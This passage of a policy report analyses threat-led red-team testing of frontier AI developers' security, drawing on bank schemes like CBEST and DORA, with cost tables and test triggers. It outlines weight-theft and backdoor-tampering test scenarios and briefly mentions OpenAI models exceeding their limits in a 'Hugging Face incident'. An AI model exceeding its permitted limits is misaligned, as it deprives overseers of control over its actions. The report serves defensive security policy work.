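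Political misuse is a more serious worry. An administration could test a company it disliked more often, leak an embarrassing result or use a finding as a pretext to halt a favoured firm's rival. Anthropic has reason to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon, and Hashim reads the October draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch".

Anthropic's June framework contains some sensible safeguards for decisions to block models. The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, act only on listed violations, and perhaps go to court before imposing a remedy. A test authority could adopt the equal-treatment rule by setting its schedule with a published formula and using the same minimum scope for every developer. Requiring it to go to court before each test would be a mistake, because a developer might delay the test for a year, and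 being tested does far less harm than having a model blocked. The authority could reasonably order tests by itself but need a judge's approval for heavy fines or long suspensions.

None of this would restrain a government determined to ignore its own rules. But such a government could already hurt a developer through contracts, export controls or investigations, so a test programme would add only modestly to the danger. The added danger would come mostly from the findings, which is another reason for the authority to keep few of them.

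Developers may also fear losing commercial secrets. An official who learned an unpublished training method from one company could take it to a job at another. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure process for submitting reports and protecting trade secrets, but this would not stop officials from using what they remember. The authority could bar its test managers from working for any frontier developer for a year or two after they leave. This would make recruitment harder, because many of the best candidates would hope to work for those companies next.

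Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may lack the expertise to keep up with fast-changing AI systems, and that developers who feel no ownership of the rules may do only the minimum to comply. Minimal compliance is less of a problem in a simulated attack than in an audit, because the result depends on whether the testers reach the dummy file. An authority without that expertise could still approve a useless scope for the test, or accept a false claim that some system was too fragile to attack.

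The Bank of England had to learn too, and it relied on outside specialists when it designed CBEST. An AI authority would have far fewer companies to understand. EU rules assign two test managers to each bank test. If the authority did the same for each of five developers, it would need only ten good people. They would be hard to recruit, but the authority could borrow some from the AI Security Institute or the national laboratories.

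### Developers in several countries

Larkfield operates in the United States, the UK and Ireland, so three governments have a good reason to care about its security, but none can test all of the company's security alone. The American authority couldn't authorise an attack on servers in Ireland. The AI Office could penalise Larkfield for poor security, but it couldn't send testers into an office in California.

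One joint test would be better than three separate ones, which would create three sets of people who know how to break in. The authority in the jurisdiction where the developer keeps its most capable models could lead and the others could observe, much as EU authorities do for a bank with branches abroad. The test would have to cover the London office and the Irish servers. Otherwise the British and European authorities would be right to ask for their own tests.

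Secrecy laws could stop this arrangement from working. If American intelligence testers took part and the government classified the whole report, Larkfield might be unable to show it to the AI Office, which could fine the company for failing to prove that its security was adequate. The lead authority should therefore plan from the start for an unclassified report on which defences failed and whether the repairs worked, with a classified annex on how a particular state might exploit the weaknesses.

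The UK would be the easiest partner for the United States because the two countries' intelligence agencies already exchange classified material. Rosen and Covino recommend that CAISI and the AI Security Institute work more closely, including through joint evaluations and staff exchanges. They mean tests of models, but staff from the two bodies could also observe each other's security tests. The EU would be a harder partner because the AI Office has no intelligence service of its own and would have to rely on national agencies for anything classified.

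A Chinese developer that sells a sufficiently capable model in Europe has the same cybersecurity duty under the AI Act as an American one, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to cooperate by letting a European authority oversee a test attack on servers in China. For such companies, the AI Office would have to rely on documents and whatever it could learn from the model.

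## Cost, frequency and proportionality for a handful of developers

Threat-led tests occupy specialists for months, so financial regulators reserve them for the firms whose failure would do the most harm. An authority for AI developers might have only six companies to oversee and could test them all, but some parts of the bank schemes work only when there are many firms.

### How regulators choose firms and set the interval

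The EU rules first select firms for testing by size. An insurer that sells no life cover, for example, qualifies only if it collects more than €1.5 billion a year in premiums and holds more than €10 billion against future claims. It must also exceed one of three higher thresholds, such as €3 billion in premiums. The European Commission lets the authority excuse a firm above the thresholds or add one of a type that has no threshold, such as a crypto company. The authority considers factors such as how much other firms depend on the firm, who threatens it and how well it monitors its own network. The ECB updates its list of banks every year.

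In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly agree on a list of firms for CBEST. The Bank of England says the regulators choose firms based on their supervisory strategy and any theme they want to examine. They can also request a test after an incident.

The EU thresholds are based on past activity, which would be a problem with AI developers. A payment company meets its threshold only after two years of high transaction volumes, but a well-funded AI start-up could rent a cluster and train a frontier model before it had two years of accounts. An authority for AI developers should probably choose which companies to test based on their planned training runs, and hold the first test before a run finishes.

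*Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (Springlex, 2022) reproduces the DORA article that lets the authority shorten or lengthen the three-year interval between threat-led tests, depending on the firm's risk profile and operational circumstances. Firms also do cheaper tests in between. Austria's FMA explains that DORA calls for ordinary tests of critical systems at least once a year, and for testing after larger changes, incidents or upgrades.

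### STAR-FS, the lighter version

UK regulators designed STAR-FS for firms that are not systemically important. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), the firm manages the test itself but, as in CBEST, hires accredited providers. The phases add up to 18 to 24 weeks. The penetration testing phase takes four to six weeks, compared with 14 in CBEST, and two scenarios are enough. The firm can leave out the formal assessment of how well it detects and responds to attacks.

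The regulator receives executive summaries and the remediation plan, and may ask for the full reports. A firm that disagrees with the findings can add caveats before the regulator sees them.

A firm can start a STAR-FS test on its own initiative. If it tells the regulators about the test, lets them comment on the scope and sends them the remediation plan, they may count the test as a supervisory assessment, which gives firms a reason to involve them.

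### What a programme for six developers would cost

Official sources give better figures for staff time than for prices. The ECB has estimated how many hours a control team needs, but the Commission's regulation refers to a cost-benefit analysis without giving any amounts.

*Adversary simulation, 2026* (Penetration Testing Cost, 2026), an anonymous price guide, estimates that a typical TIBER-EU or CBEST test costs $200,000 to $600,000 or more, including $50,000 to $150,000 for threat intelligence. The guide is weak evidence, and it assumes the attack lasts 8 to 12 weeks, while the EU now requires at least 12.

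The range is plausible, though. Suppose a red team of three, the smallest the EU allows, spends 12 weeks on the attack and six on planning and reports, while two analysts spend four weeks on intelligence. That is 62 person-weeks of work, which would cost about $500,000 at an assumed $8,000 per person-week.

A test of a frontier developer should be larger. The calculation below covers six developers and uses these assumptions. Only the control team's hours are based on official figures, the upper end of the ECB's estimates.

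- **Testers and analysts:** Eight testers spend 20 weeks on the attack and six on planning and reports. Three analysts spend 10 weeks on intelligence. Together they work 238 person-weeks, at $8,000 a week.
- **The developer's staff:** A control team of five works about 3,100 hours. The blue team spends 900 hours on its report and on replaying the attack. Each hour costs $300.
- **The authority's staff:** Each test takes 60 person-weeks of work by test managers and supervisors, who each work 45 weeks a year. Four other people, such as a lawyer and technical specialists, support the whole programme. Each employee costs $250,000 a year.

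| Per year | Each developer tested every three years | Each developer tested every year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2 | 6 |
| Testers' and analysts' time | 476 person-weeks | 1,428 person-weeks |
| Testers' and analysts' fees | $3.8 million | $11.4 million |
| Developers' staff time | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Authority's staff | 7 people, $1.8 million | 12 people, $3.0 million |
| Total | $8.0 million | $21.6 million |

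If the developers also paid for the authority, each would spend about $1.3 million a year if tested every three years, or $3.6 million a year if tested annually. For Larkfield, the fictional developer, that is about 0.07% or 0.18% of an assumed $2 billion in revenue. The cheaper programme would cost Larkfield less than leaving its training cluster idle for two days.

These totals leave out repairs, which could cost more than the tests, and any damage to a training run. But even if scarce AI specialists charged twice as much, yearly tests would cost each developer about $5.5 million, still under 0.3% of Larkfield's revenue.

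The supply of testers limits testing more than money does. If no tester may work for two frontier developers in the same year, testing every year would require 48 red team members, while testing every three years would require 16.

### Slow tests and fast-changing companies

An average CBEST takes 9 to 12 months. Suppose Larkfield replaces its main training cluster every 18 months, and a test starts on the day a new cluster opens. If the test takes 10 months, Larkfield has 8 months to benefit from the repairs before it replaces the cluster. If tests start every three years, the next cluster would never be tested.

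Some findings would still be useful after the cluster is replaced. If the same people approve access and investigate alarms at the new site, they will probably make the same mistakes there. Findings about network settings or particular machines would become outdated much sooner.

Testing every year at the same pace isn't a good option because Larkfield would be under test almost all the time. The full EU timetable takes about 60 weeks, which is longer than a year.

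The authority could save time on preparation without shortening the attack. Larkfield could keep a control team in place, update its scope document whenever it moved the weights, and sign contracts with testers in advance. The Commission already lets intelligence providers start from a general threat description that the authority supplies. Six frontier developers would face many of the same attackers, so one description could serve them all. A small test could then start within weeks.

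### Fixed dates or triggers

The authority could also tie tests to events. Each option has a weakness, so it would make sense to combine them.

| When to test | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed cycle | Developers can't easily avoid it | Large changes happen between tests |
| When a new site opens | Testers can attack before the real weights arrive | Defenders don't yet know what normal traffic looks like |
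| When a model is more dangerous | The effort matches the value of the target | The developer may understate what the model can do |
| After an incident | The test checks repairs that a real attack has shown to be necessary | A theft that nobody notices triggers nothing |

The opening of a new data centre is probably the best trigger for a test, because nobody can dispute that it has happened. The red team could try to steal a dummy weight file while the cluster is still empty and there is no training run to disrupt. It should repeat a few steps some months later, when real work has started and staff have had time to create shortcuts.

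A test triggered by a dangerous model has to happen before the model is finished. If Larkfield measured the model's abilities first, the weights would already exist, and a thief could steal them during the test. The computing power planned for the training run would be a less precise trigger, but the authority could check it before training began.

Tests after incidents are good for checking repairs, but they don't measure ordinary vigilance well because defenders who have just dealt with a real intruder will be unusually alert. A developer might also hesitate to report an incident if it knew a long test would follow. The authority could limit such tests to the route the attackers used.

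One workable combination would be a full test of each developer every two years, plus an average of one short test a year in response to a trigger. If a short test used four testers for eight weeks, 1,000 hours of the developer's staff time and 15 person-weeks from the authority, and the other assumptions were unchanged, the whole programme would cost about $15 million a year.

### What AI agents change

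Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems suggests that AI agents have made some attacks faster. In comments published with the Bank of England's 2025 findings, the National Cyber Security Centre says AI has made phishing easier. But this evidence doesn't compare the cost of a whole attack with and without agents, so it can't show how much cheaper attacks have become.

If AI agents did half the red team's work, the programme would save about $5 million of its $21.6 million yearly cost. The control team, blue team, intelligence analysts and test managers would still have about as much to do, so the cost of a threat-led test would fall more slowly than the cost of the attack within it.

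Old test results also become less reassuring as attacks take less human effort. Suppose a defence held in 2026 because a skilled person would have needed two months to find a way past it. It may not hold for long once an AI agent can try every night.

Agents could be most useful for repeating simple checks. Every night, one could start from an ordinary researcher's account at Larkfield, look for the weight store and try to send out a small piece of the dummy file. If a change to the network reopened a closed route, Larkfield would know the next day, whereas with only a test every three years the route might stay open for years.

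These checks can supplement a threat-led test but not replace it. Defenders would soon recognise the nightly attack, so it would show whether an alarm went off but not whether anyone would have acted on it. A software agent can't walk into an office, and it would attack only the systems Larkfield chose, with no authority to question the choice. The checks would fit best into the ordinary testing that DORA requires between threat-led tests.

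Permanent testing also creates new risks. The agent needs a login that always works, and anyone who stole its logs would learn which attacks had succeeded. It also has to stay within its limits, which OpenAI's models failed to do in the Hugging Face incident.

Choosing a model for the testing company's agents is also awkward. If the agents ran on a rival developer's servers, their prompts could reveal Larkfield's weaknesses to that rival. Larkfield could supply its own model instead, but it would then control the testers' main tool.

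### What is lost with only six firms

The Bank of England's 2025 report combined 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure, which made it hard to trace a weakness to one firm. An authority that tested two AI developers a year couldn't offer the same anonymity, because each could work out the other's score from its own score and the published average.

The authority could wait to publish until it had tested all six developers, but by then the earliest results would be about three years old. It would do better to publish only advice on repairs, as with pooled tests, or to combine the developers' results with those of cloud hosts and other companies that protect similar secrets.

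Benchmarks would also be less reliable for the same reason. The Bank of England advises firms to compare their threat intelligence work with that of their peers. Larkfield would have only five peers, all of them competitors, and one unusual result could greatly change an average across so few companies.

A small sector also struggles to support specialised testers. According to Pen Test Partners, a company that sells STAR-FS tests, the certified people who lead the attack need 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience and 4,000 hours testing financial institutions. An equivalent rule for testing AI developers would exclude almost everyone at first. A tester who worked on one of the six developers' tests each year would gain about 1,000 hours a year and need four years to reach 4,000.

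Testing every three years would bring red-team companies only about $3.3 million a year in total. If three companies shared the work, so that developers could change testers, each would earn about $1.1 million a year, which isn't enough to pay eight specialists $200,000 each. The companies would need other clients, or the authority would have to pay them a retainer to keep their teams together.

Testers could qualify partly through experience in other sectors. The Malta Financial Services Authority's *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) examines whether experience gained under non-EU schemes such as CBEST can count towards DORA's requirements for testers. An AI authority could similarly accept experience of testing banks as evidence of general attacking skill, and examine candidates separately on training clusters and weight stores.

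### Smaller developers and open weights

A full test would be out of proportion for most small developers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend nearly a tenth of it on outside testers and analysts alone. A test like STAR-FS, with three people working for 10 weeks, would cost about $240,000, or 1.2% of revenue. The authority should make the assessment of detection compulsory, though, because noticing a large transfer is so important.

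However, a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A company with 30 employees might train a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, and the company's low revenue wouldn't deter anyone from stealing it. The authority should require a full test in such a case and could pay for it through a levy on the largest developers.

Developers that publish their models' weights need a different test. Attackers don't need to steal weights that anyone can download, but they could tamper with them before publication. A hidden backdoor would spread to everyone who downloaded the model. The red team should therefore try to alter the training pipeline, using a replica where necessary, and to replace a harmless test file in the system that publishes the weights.

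A developer that publishes its model weights may still have secrets to protect, including its training methods and any stronger model it keeps private. If it publishes the weights of every model within a few weeks of finishing it, the authority could reasonably drop the scenario in which someone steals them, because the thief would have them only a few weeks before everyone else.
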